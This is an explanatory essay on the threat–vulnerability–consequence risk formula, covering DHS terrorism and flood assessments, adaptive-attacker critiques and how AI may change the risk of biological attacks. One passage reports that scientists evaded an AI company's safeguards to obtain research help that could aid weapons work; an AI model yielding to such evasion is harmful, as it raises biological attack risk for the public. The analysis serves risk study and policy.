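# The threat–vulnerability–consequence risk formula applied to AI-enabled catastrophic threats

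## What does the formula say, and how are its numbers obtained?

The threat–vulnerability–consequence formula estimates the risk of a deliberate attack by multiplying three numbers: the probability that someone attempts the attack (threat, T), the probability that the attempt succeeds (vulnerability, V), and the harm a successful attack causes (consequence, C). In symbols, R = T × V × C. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created after the September 2001 attacks, has used the formula and looser versions of it to compare targets, rank infrastructure and allocate grants. The same three terms can describe how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the risk of a biological, cyber or infrastructure attack. An AI system might lead more people to attempt an attack, help more attempts succeed, or make successful attacks more harmful.

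### Three numbers and the conditions on them

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Henry Willis and three colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, defines the three terms. Threat is the probability of a specific kind of attack on a specific target during a specific period, usually a year. A threat requires both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the probability that damage occurs, given that the attack occurs. In the report's example, a hotel and a fortified military base might face the same chance of a car bomb, but the bomb is more likely to do serious damage at the hotel. Consequence is the average damage, given that the attack occurs and does damage.

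T is a probability per year, V is a number between 0 and 1 with no unit, and C is measured in deaths, injuries or dollars. Their product is therefore a yearly figure, for example deaths per year. Each kind of damage needs its own V and C, because an attack may be very likely to wreck a building but unlikely to kill anyone in it.

Write A for "someone attempts the attack this year" and S for "the attempt succeeds". The expected loss, meaning the average over all the ways the year could go, is

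E[loss] = P(A) × P(S given A) × E[loss given A and S]

and the three factors on the right are T, V and C. The equation holds because the other branches add nothing: without an attempt there is no loss, and a failed attempt costs nothing either. (That last part is a simplification, as Willis and colleagues acknowledge.)

In an invented example, analysts put the chance of a particular attack on a port terminal this year at 2 percent, its chance of success at 30 percent, and the average death toll of a successful attack at 500. There is then a 98 percent chance of no attack, a 1.4 percent chance of a failed one, and a 0.6 percent chance of a successful one, so the expected loss is 0.006 × 500, or 3 deaths a year. Nearly all years would have no deaths, and a rare one would have hundreds. An attack with a one in 100,000 chance of being attempted, the same chance of success, and a toll of one million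 also has an expected loss of 3 deaths a year, which is why Willis and colleagues warn that an average can misrepresent rare, extreme events.

It is easy to forget that V and C are conditional, and the resulting errors would not stand out in a spreadsheet. If the analyst sets V to the overall chance of a successful attack this year, 0.6 percent, instead of the chance that an attack succeeds once someone tries, T is counted twice and the answer drops from 3 deaths to 0.06. If C is averaged over all attempts instead of only successful ones, it falls from 500 deaths to 150. V is then counted twice, and the answer is 0.9 deaths.

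If T and V are scores on a scale of 1 to 5, the product is no longer an expected loss. It fits only a much weaker claim, R = f(T,V,C), which is that risk depends in some way on the three terms. A weighted sum or a colour-coded table would fit that claim too. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted this function as a way of breaking the problem into parts, but rejected the product formula as a tool for calculating terrorism risk. DHS used both, and it is often hard to tell which one produced a given figure.

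### How DHS came to use it

The formula is much older than DHS. The National Research Council committee traced what may be its earliest use to nineteenth-century forecasts of flood risk on the Thames. Engineers call the general approach probabilistic risk assessment. They assign probabilities to a chain of events, then add up the expected harm.

DHS used the three terms before there was an agreed way of combining them. The Congressional Research Service (2005) was already describing risk assessment as the integration of threat, vulnerability and consequence information. Willis and colleagues found that some people arguing about grants used "risk" to refer to the places terrorists wanted to hit, while others used it to refer to the places with exposed infrastructure. They urged DHS to settle on expected annual consequences, which is what the product formula gives when its terms keep their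 units.

DHS defined threat and vulnerability essentially as RAND did, but its definitions of risk did not require multiplying the terms. In its 2006 National Infrastructure Protection Plan, the framework for protecting assets such as power plants and water systems, DHS defined risk as a "measure of potential harm that encompasses threat, vulnerability, and consequence". The 2008 edition of its official glossary, the *Risk Lexicon*, defined risk only as a potential for harm "assessed as a function of" the same three terms. In a later edition, DHS (2010) explained that, for calculation, threat is generally the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack, and vulnerability is the likelihood that the attack succeeds once attempted.

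In 2016, DHS asked RAND to design a new national risk assessment. RAND's resulting report, *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018), covers natural hazards as well as deliberate threats.

### Floods, where the numbers exist

Flood risk is an example of the formula applied with good data. The threat is the river's discharge, the volume of water passing per second. Hydrologists express it as an annual exceedance probability, the chance that the flow exceeds a given rate in a year, which they estimate from stream-gauge records. To assess vulnerability, analysts estimate how high the water would stand at that flow, then whether the levee would hold at that height. Consequence is the property loss from a flood of that extent, which they estimate from how damage has varied with water depth in past floods.

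In a hypothetical example, a flow has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, a levee has a 10 percent chance of failing under that flow, and a failure would cause $500 million in losses behind the levee. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of $500,000 a year. A real assessment repeats this calculation across the whole range of flows.

Each input is based on something physical, but that does not make it easy to estimate. During Hurricane Katrina, the surge overtopped some of New Orleans's defences, while others collapsed at water levels below those they were designed for, because the soil under them was weaker than expected. An analyst who compared only the height of the water with the height of the wall would have underestimated V. T is also hard to estimate, because a gauge record of 50 to 100 years is too short to support a firm estimate of a 1,000-year flood, so hydrologists add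 geological traces of older floods.

The National Research Council committee noted that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10, or more, is not uncommon even in mature risk assessments. If a factor of ten separates the two ends of the range, the $500,000 above could stand for anything from about $160,000 to $1.6 million. Flood analysts can check their maps by counting how often each zone floods, a kind of test that terrorism analysts mostly lack. The committee judged DHS's natural hazard models to be near the state of the art, and the chance to check them is a large part of the reason.

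Raising a levee lowers V without changing the rainfall. But better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, so C gradually rises as V falls. The committee listed this among the deeper uncertainties of flood analysis, along with changes in river flow from climate and land development. The three terms are therefore not perfectly separate even for floods, although the link between V and C develops over years of construction, which planners can observe.

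### What DHS put in for terrorism

DHS's Strategic Homeland Infrastructure Risk Assessment (SHIRA), a yearly comparison of attack scenarios across sectors such as energy, banking and water, was an attempt to apply the product formula to terrorism. *Threat-Based Approach to Risk* (French, Kim and Vasilev, 2008) describes the procedure but states that there have been too few attacks to estimate their probability statistically.

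DHS used expert rankings instead of frequencies. Intelligence analysts graded attackers' capability and intent. The government agencies responsible for each sector graded how easily an attacker could recognise the asset, how well its countermeasures would work and how well it would withstand damage. DHS then converted each grade to a value between 0 and 1, as a "proxy for probability", and multiplied the values together. For consequence, the agencies graded deaths, economic loss and psychological impact from 0 to 4. DHS averaged these three grades and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100.

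French and colleagues accurately call the final figure the expected severity of the consequence, but severity on this scale is not proportional to harm. The grade for deaths is 2 above 100 deaths, 3 above 1,000 and 4 above 10,000, so each tenfold increase in deaths adds one point. Two invented scenarios, scored on deaths alone, show the effect. The first would kill 200 people and has a 20 percent chance of happening and succeeding; the second would kill 20,000 and has a 5 percent chance. Their expected losses are 40 and 1,000 deaths. Their consequences score 50 and 100 on the SHIRA scale, so the products are 10 and 5. The first scenario therefore ranks higher despite having one twenty-fifth of the expected deaths, which is a flaw for anyone concerned with catastrophe.

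DHS also warns in its lexicon that the numbers from any such scoring method have no meaning outside that method, and that analysts cannot compare them with numbers from another.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, departed further from the formula's definitions in its grant programmes. In 2008 it awarded more than 6,000 homeland security grants worth over $7 billion, and more than half of its grant money went through programmes that used some form of risk analysis. Congress had required FEMA to evaluate risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but FEMA set V to 1.0 for every applicant. The National Research Council committee attributed this partly to FEMA lacking the staff and time to assess the vulnerability of everyone who might apply.

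In the product formula, V = 1 means that every attempted attack succeeds, everywhere. A city that spends its grant on better protection therefore gets the same vulnerability score the following year, which is odd for a programme that pays for protection.

For the two remaining terms, FEMA let threat contribute 20 percent of the risk score and consequence 80 percent, or 10 and 90 percent in some programmes that also served other hazards. Such weights matter in a sum, but in a product they would not change anyone's relative score, because multiplying every threat score by 0.2 and every consequence score by 0.8 reduces all the results by the same proportion. FEMA was therefore presumably adding the terms, which is consistent with the risk function but not with the product formula. The choice can determine who gets the money. For example, if one hypothetical city has a threat score of 20 and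 a consequence score of 100, and another has a threat score of 100 and a consequence score of 60, the 20/80 weighted sum puts the first city ahead, 84 to 68, while the product puts the second ahead by three to one.

Population dominated FEMA's consequence term, which in turn dominated the total. The committee concluded that, to a first approximation, the method used population as a surrogate for risk, and it recommended that FEMA be open about this. FEMA staff said that grant recipients found the approximation relatively acceptable.

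Willis and colleagues had already compared cities' shares of population with their shares of expected terrorism losses in a commercial catastrophe model. Population did hardly better than assigning the shares at random, while population multiplied by population density did much better. This suggests that population is a poor substitute for the terms FEMA left out, but it doesn't prove that FEMA's money went to the wrong places, because the losses came from a model rather than from records of real attacks.

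DHS's work on clusters of infrastructure had the opposite fault, too much precision. Experts rated a site's fences, gates, access control and similar features, weighted the ratings and averaged them into an index for the site. DHS then averaged the sites into a Regional Vulnerability Index with four significant figures. In a demonstration with made-up data for downtown Chicago, the index went from 52.48 to 68.78 after a set of security improvements, and DHS presented this as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". (The index rose by 31.06 percent. It is built from scores for protective measures, so presumably higher meant safer.)

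The National Research Council committee asked what had fallen by 31 percent. Nobody could tell whether the expected yearly loss had dropped, for example from $1 billion to $690 million, or whether threat and consequence had entered the calculation at all. The committee also tested the effect of a 20 percent error in either direction. The "before" figure could then be as high as 63 and the "after" figure as low as 55, which would turn the improvement into a decline. This is the worst case because it requires the two errors to run in opposite directions, and the same experts rating the same sites might well err in the same direction both times. But even if the direction of the change is right, the figures are too imprecise to support the ".06".

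### What a zero does

Because the formula multiplies its three terms, the risk is zero if any term is zero, however large the other two are. This alarmed people who had to use the formula in the field. The result is correct when the term really is zero, since an attack that nobody will ever attempt causes no expected loss.

In April 2010 DHS's Protective Security Advisors, who assess sites around the country, objected to what the formula implied for special events such as a presidential inauguration or the Super Bowl. These events are often highly vulnerable, with severe possible consequences, but there may be no credible intelligence of a plot. If an analyst records that absence as T = 0, the calculated risk is zero, and no barrier or checkpoint the advisors might propose can reduce it.

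Analysts at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, responded with an alternative called the Gravitational Risk Procedure, or GRiP. They treated T, V and C as the three dimensions of a cube, each running from 0 to 100, and asked a small group of advisors to assign a risk score to every corner. The risk at any point inside is an average of the eight corner scores, each weighted by the inverse square of its distance from the point. Nearer corners therefore count for more, as in the law of gravity, which gives the procedure its name. With all three terms at 50, GRiP gives a risk of 53.6, while the product formula, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, gives 12.5.

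The advisors gave a score of 92 out of 100 to the case with maximum consequence, maximum vulnerability and no threat. This avoids the zero that multiplying the three factors would give. It also means that raising the threat from its minimum to its maximum adds only 8 points, so the score hardly depends on whether there is an attacker. The score may be a reasonable measure of how exposed a stadium is, but it cannot be an expected loss, which would be zero without an attacker.

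The Argonne analysts suspected a simpler explanation, that the advisors were reading "zero" as "very small", and this seems right. Suppose a successful attack on the event would kill 5,000 people and V is 0.8. If T is 0, the expected loss is 0. If T is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 4 deaths, and barriers that halve V reduce it to 2. Using a small non-zero T resolves the advisors' complaint and still gives the result in deaths. But someone has to choose between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand without a known plot to base the choice on, and that choice changes the expected loss tenfold.

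## Does the formula hold when attackers adapt?

In 2010, the National Research Council committee rejected the product formula for terrorism for two reasons. Threat, vulnerability and consequence usually depend on one another, and there are feedbacks, in which a decision aimed at one term also changes the others. The committee thought analysts could in principle handle the dependence by estimating each term conditional on the others and then multiplying as before, but it saw no such simple fix for the feedbacks. Unlike the weather, an adaptive adversary seeks out the weak spot by observing defences and changing target, method or timing in response.

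### When the terms move together

Even before attackers adapt, correlations among the formula's terms can reverse the ranking of two targets. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula does not adjust for these correlations.

Suppose two invented targets, X and Y, have the same T, and each spends half its time in each of two states. X is a railway station. In quiet hours the guards check nearly everyone, so V is 0.1, and a successful attack would kill 10 people, so C is 10. At rush hour they check almost nobody, so V is 0.9, and C is 90. Y is an exhibition hall that brings in extra guards for its big events. On those days V is 0.1 and C is 110, and on other days V is 0.9 and C is 30.

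An analyst who averages each term separately gets a V of 0.5 for both targets, with a C of 50 for X and 70 for Y. The products are 25 deaths per attempt at X and 35 at Y, so Y ranks higher. Working out the loss in each state and then averaging gives (1 + 81)/2 = 41 for X and (11 + 27)/2 = 19 for Y, which is the opposite ranking. The gap is the covariance of V and C, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

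average of (V × C) = average V × average C + covariance

The covariance is +16 at X and −16 at Y.

The formula still works in this example if the analyst takes its definitions literally. C counts only successful attacks, and 90 percent of the successes at X come at rush hour, so C should be 82 instead of 50, and 0.5 × 82 is 41. (For Y the right figure is 38.) But the analyst has to know about the rush hour to make this correction. DHS's yearly infrastructure comparison collected separate grades for vulnerability and consequence, and an analyst cannot tell from those whether the two are high at the same times.

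So far, the example has assumed that the attacker arrives at random. An attacker who wanted to succeed would come to X at rush hour, and the loss per attempt would be 81. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who waits until the chance of success on a given day reaches some threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, so they attack less often but succeed more often when they do. V therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, which the formula does not include.

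### When the attacker sees the ranking

In one of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the list. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and picks the one in the middle. The ranking is self-defeating because listing the top two attacks as the most likely reduced their probability to zero.

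A less confident attacker might trust the defender's judgement and attempt whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would come true just as reliably if the attacker trusted it. The same list can therefore be accurate or inaccurate depending on how the attacker uses it.

These examples depend on the attacker knowing the ranking. An agency can try to keep it secret, but the fences and guards it pays for may reveal it. Brown and Cox's main example applies even if the ranking stays secret.

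### When the attacker learns more than the defender

An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, perhaps on two port cities. Both sides know that A has a 30 percent chance of succeeding and B a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if successful. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and does not care how many people die, so the defences do not affect which attack it chooses.

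If the attacker can find out nothing more, the defender should put everything into B, as a conventional assessment would advise. Defending B heavily saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can learn in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which has a 30 percent chance of success. Defending B heavily still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence now saves 480,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000, and is the better plan.

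The defender has the same information in both cases. V for B rises from 0.6 to 1 because the attacker no longer attempts B when it would fail, and T for B falls from 1 to 0.6. The product formula gives the right answer with those inputs, but the defender can only find them by asking what the attacker could learn.

The attacker's research matters only if it could change whether they prefer A or B. If it could only move B's chance to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25, the attacker would still prefer B whatever they learned, and defending B heavily would still be correct.

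Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both options and prefers A when both would work. The probability of an attack on A is then 0.3, against 0.4 when only B can be tested and 0 when neither can. (Their text lists the possible values as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but their own cases give 0, 0.3 or 0.4.) They call such a collection of possible probabilities an uncertainty set, and recommend robust choice: pick the defence whose worst expected loss, over the whole set, is smallest. Their assumptions imply these expected deaths:

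| What the attacker can learn | Defend A heavily | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The worst figure in the last column is 144,000, far below the worst in the other two, so the split is the robust choice. If the attacker turns out to know nothing, the split results in 60,000 extra expected deaths. A defender who is sure the attacker cannot test A, and thinks there is less than a 62.5 percent chance that the attacker can test B, would do better on average by concentrating on B. A defender using robust choice sets that judgement aside even when there are good grounds for it, so the method makes most sense when the defender has no basis for judging what the attacker can test.

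Brown and Cox's numbers do not support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both options. They reason that only then might there be no attack, and the probability of an attack, T, does fall to 0.72. But every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack is also 0.72. That is higher than the 0.6 when the attacker can learn nothing, so the expected loss rises even though T falls.

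Records of past attacks do not necessarily solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46 percent of the time and attacks of type B 11 percent, so type A looks like the one to defend against. The defender does not know that elite attackers have carried out nearly all the type A attacks, and ordinary ones nearly all the type B attacks:

| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
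|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. If better defences against type A push everyone to type B, the overall success rate rises from 29 percent to about 49 percent, although the defender expected it to fall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which can also mislead people about medical treatments, but patients do not all switch treatments in response to the published table.

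### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

DHS faced these objections over its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006 under a presidential directive requiring a new assessment every two years. The assessment's software traced hypothetical attacks from the decision to attack to the resulting harm, using an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability on each branch. It used the results to rank 28 biological agents. Experts supplied probabilities for the attackers' choices in the same way as for chance events.

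DHS asked for an outside review, and in 2008 a separate National Research Council committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee mainly objected that, in a problem this complex, the probability that an attacker chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also reported mathematical mistakes and models of disease spread that needed data nobody had. DHS had published only relative risks, without the constant needed to convert them to absolute ones, so readers could see which agent ranked first but not whether its expected toll was ten deaths or ten thousand. DHS had also used the same probabilities for every attack in a series, although the committee thought a first attack would change every assumption.

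Five members of the committee made the case to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that if DHS had applied its method before September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying these by the deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is less convincing than the committee's main objection, because any scenario has a small probability if the analyst describes it in enough detail, and the total over all scenarios need not be small. That objection is that fixed probabilities do not rise when a target becomes easier to hit or more attractive.

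In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was a real mistake, and that correcting it had not affected the results. It denied having treated terrorists as a force of nature, since the intelligence analysts had discussed attackers' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. According to DHS, one committee member had accepted in a meeting that analysts could account for an adversary's intelligence in this way. DHS also pointed to a simpler parallel analysis that had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its priorities. This agreement is some reassurance about the calculations, but both analyses could still be wrong about attackers.

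Barry Ezell, who had co-written a technical note supporting DHS's reply, continued the defence with four colleagues in 2010. Brown and Cox quote them as calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows, for terrorism as much as for natural hazards. In a later exchange, Ezell added that analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the critics' methods would work at full scale.

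Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot use knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts' predictions of what other nations or combatants will do are slightly worse than random guesses.

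Ezell and colleagues are right that probability theory can handle an opponent. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out could assign each possibility a probability and average over the rows of the first table above. Brown and Cox accept this in their first paper, where they call for modelling the attacker's future information. The remaining dispute is whether experts can do that modelling in their heads and report a single number. Even in the two-port example, with only two attacks and one or two things for the attacker to learn, the right numbers are not obvious. It is hard to believe anyone could do it reliably for 28 agents and an 18-stage event tree.

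Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Ezell's co-authors included the manager of DHS's assessment. Gregory Parnell, who chaired the 2008 committee, and Gerald Brown, who sat on it, each proposed his own replacement model.

### Making the attacker's choice an output

In a defender–attacker–defender model, the defender first invests in protection. The attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack still available. The defender then uses what it invested in to limit the damage. Analysts solve the model backwards. They work out the defender's best response to each attack, then the attacker's best attack against each defence, and finally the defence for which that best attack does the least damage.

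The 2008 review includes a small numerical example by Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*. With a budget of 3 units, the defender can afford the following options. The entries give the expected damage before any response:

| Investment | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
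| Option 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

If experts had given attack 2 a probability of 70 percent and the others 15 percent each, the expected damage would be about 6.1 with option 1 and 7.6 with option 2, so the defender would buy option 1. An attacker who saw this would switch to attack 1 and do 10 units of damage, the same as if the defender had bought nothing. In the model, the defender buys option 2 instead. Once the defender divides the response between the two worst attacks, the expected damage falls from 8 to 6.5.

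*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) applies a model of this type to bioterrorism, adding uncertainty about whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. Parnell said in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can produce a different ranking and may underestimate the risk. The data were made up, so the exercise shows that this can happen, but not how far wrong DHS's ranking was. The underestimate is also partly built into the method. Fixed probabilities give a weighted average of the damage from the possible attacks, which cannot exceed the damage from the worst one, and a damage-maximising attacker picks the worst one.

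DHS had already objected to the assumption that attackers choose the most damaging attack. Attackers would have to know which attack that is, and DHS pointed out that the US government could not always predict this even after a decade of modelling. A realistic model would need data on the consequences attackers expect, which DHS said did not exist.

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's review, argues that if attackers are less capable than the model assumes, or want something other than maximum damage, the defender does no worse than the model predicts. That is true of the total damage, but the defender may still spend money on the wrong option. Against an attacker certain to use attack 2, option 1 would have limited the damage to 5, compared with 8 under option 2.

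The models also need a lot of information. Even Brown and colleagues' full example, with six defence strategies, three attacks and two kinds of response, needs 18 damage estimates and 36 estimates of how much each response would help, as well as costs and resource limits. The committee expected DHS's existing consequence models to supply the damage figures. Parnell and colleagues likewise kept a role for probabilistic risk assessment in estimating attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of attacks, and their proposal mainly replaces experts' guesses about which attack comes next.

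It still leaves us to guess whether anyone will attack at all. The committee recommended dropping the frequency of attacks from the calculation, and in Brown and colleagues' example an attack always happens. The 6.5 units are therefore damage per attack. Comparing them with a yearly flood loss would also require the probability of an attack in a given year.

Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise that allows for uncertainty about the attacker. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain that the analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's aims, capabilities, beliefs and style of strategic reasoning, then solves the problem from the opponent's side. Repeating this with different draws from those probabilities produces a forecast of the opponent's actions, and the defender chooses the best response to it. *Computational adversarial risk analysis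 for general security games* (2025) notes that alternating between simulating the attacker and optimising the defence takes substantial computation. The method also requires experts to judge what attackers want and know, instead of directly judging what they will do. Intelligence agencies may have evidence about an established group's aims and knowledge, but will have much less for a group that has not yet formed.

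## Which terms does AI change in biological threats?

An AI system could change all three terms for a biological attack. If people believe a chatbot can make up for skills they lack, more of them might attempt an attack, which would raise T. With AI's help, those who try might get further in the laboratory or avoid detection for longer, which would raise V. Skilled attackers might use AI to design a more harmful agent, which would raise C. Analysts use the term "uplift" for the increase in a person's ability to do harm beyond what existing tools allow.

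Countermeasures can also affect more than one term. A model that refuses dangerous requests lowers V for attackers who depend on it. In August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Preparedness lowers C, but lowers T only if would-be attackers expect it to work.

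### Where to count capability

RAND's definition of threat requires capability as well as intent, but capability also affects whether an attempt succeeds. Analysts therefore have to decide when an attempt begins, or they may count the same uplift twice.

Suppose one person every ten years sets out to make a biological weapon, 1 percent of such people finish it, and a finished weapon works 20 percent of the time. AI then doubles the share who finish. If an attempt begins when the person sets out, T stays at 0.1 a year and V rises from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. If it begins when the person uses a finished weapon, T rises from 0.001 to 0.002 a year and V stays at 20 percent. Under both conventions, successful attacks rise from 0.0002 to 0.0004 a year. But an analyst using the second convention might double T because more people can make the weapon, and then double V because AI makes attackers more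 capable. The result would be 0.0008 attacks a year, four times the original rate instead of twice.

Another mistake is to assume that the new attackers are as good as the old ones. In this invented example, T is the expected number of attempts a year, which is almost the same as a probability when the number is small:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
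| Skilled actors | 0.02 | 5% | 0.0010 |
| Novices added by AI | 0.08 | 0.5% | 0.0004 |
| Everyone | 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.0014 |

AI raises T fivefold, but average V falls from 5 to 1.4 percent, so expected successes rise by only 40 percent. An analyst who updated T but kept the old V would wrongly estimate 0.005 successes a year, a fivefold rise. Cox's objection about correlated terms applies here, because the analyst has treated T and V as independent. Average V falls because it now includes many people who would probably fail, not because anyone has become less dangerous.

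AI could cause the same 40 percent rise without attracting any novices, by raising the skilled actors' chance of success from 5 to 7 percent.

### Turning test results into risk estimates

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, proposed comparing pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the attacker uses AI. Each scenario has five steps, from the idea to the use of the weapon, and Walsh multiplied the chances of completing each step to get an overall probability. He tried this with data from an OpenAI study in which 100 people did planning tasks, half of them with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. He used experts' accuracy scores for the answers as a stand-in for the chance of completing each step. The overall probability was 0.5 percent without the chatbot and 1.7 percent with it. With an assumed toll of 100,000 deaths, the expected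 number of deaths rises from 500 to 1,700.

These figures illustrate the method but are poor evidence about AI. Writing an accurate answer does not show that someone could complete the step, as Walsh acknowledges, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Multiplying five scores also magnifies small differences, since a 28 percent gain at each step more than triples the product. OpenAI assigned the tasks, so the data do not measure how many people would want to attempt an attack, and the results are in deaths per scenario rather than per year.

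Walsh held consequence (C) fixed, arguing that nobody had shown that AI could design agents that conventional methods could not eventually produce. He also warned that probability and consequence are not independent, because a more harmful agent may be harder to acquire and a more severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public health response.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, went further and estimated yearly deaths. He considered only "lone wolves", meaning groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and only attacks meant to cause an epidemic. His model multiplies six factors:

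- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also manage it in the real world, without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

The first and fourth factors correspond to T, the second, third and fifth to V, and the last to C.

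Righetti then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. In his model, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, because he thinks the added people are less likely to try than those with doctorates in laboratory biology.

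In his model, T also depends heavily on the definition of an attempt. If his baseline rates of intent apply to everyone in each group, the model implies two or three attempts a year and a V of about 0.06 percent. If an attempt counts only when the person is able to carry out the attack, it implies about 0.0075 attempts a year and a V of 20 percent.

Righetti counts help with planning under the third factor, real-world success, but in his summary table he keeps that factor the same and doubles the share of people without biology doctorates who would try. Part of the sevenfold rise therefore comes from an assumption about intent, which capability tests don't measure.

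Righetti's median estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the second figure. The top 5 percent of that distribution alone would add more than 15,000 deaths to the average, so the expected loss must be higher than 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the report and gave a median estimate of 8,000. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they could see his model and estimates when they made their own.

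RAND Europe instead scored specialised biological software, such as programs that design proteins. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the team found 1,131 tools, chose 57 of the most advanced, and scored them on misuse-relevant capabilities and on maturity and availability. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 were red (high concern) and another 15 were amber (needing case-by-case assessment). More than 60 percent of the red tools are open source, so their developers cannot recall them.

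A tool's capabilities affect vulnerability and consequence, while its availability affects how many people could use it, which is part of threat. The index leaves out intent, the other steps of an attack and the number of deaths. Like DHS's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, it can be used to identify the highest-ranked items but not to estimate how many deaths to expect. Zakaria lists threat modelling, the study of who might attack and how, among the improvements for future assessments.

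Scoring tools one at a time can also miss what happens when people combine them. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which worked with RAND on the index, says he expects people to put biological questions to AI agents that run specialised tools and explain the results. A novice could then use a program that only a specialist can operate today, even though the program itself had not changed.

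### The evidence for each term

Evidence about T is scarce because people planning attacks hide their intentions. *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five case studies of biological research that could have aided weapons development. The users were scientists who had evaded Anthropic's controls, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company was uncertain of their aims. These cases are not enough to estimate an annual probability, because they come from one company, the users' intent is unclear, and there is no way to count the cases the company missed.

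The evidence about part of V is much better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in mid-2025, they used harmless materials to work on tasks that together model making a virus. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

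The difference could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

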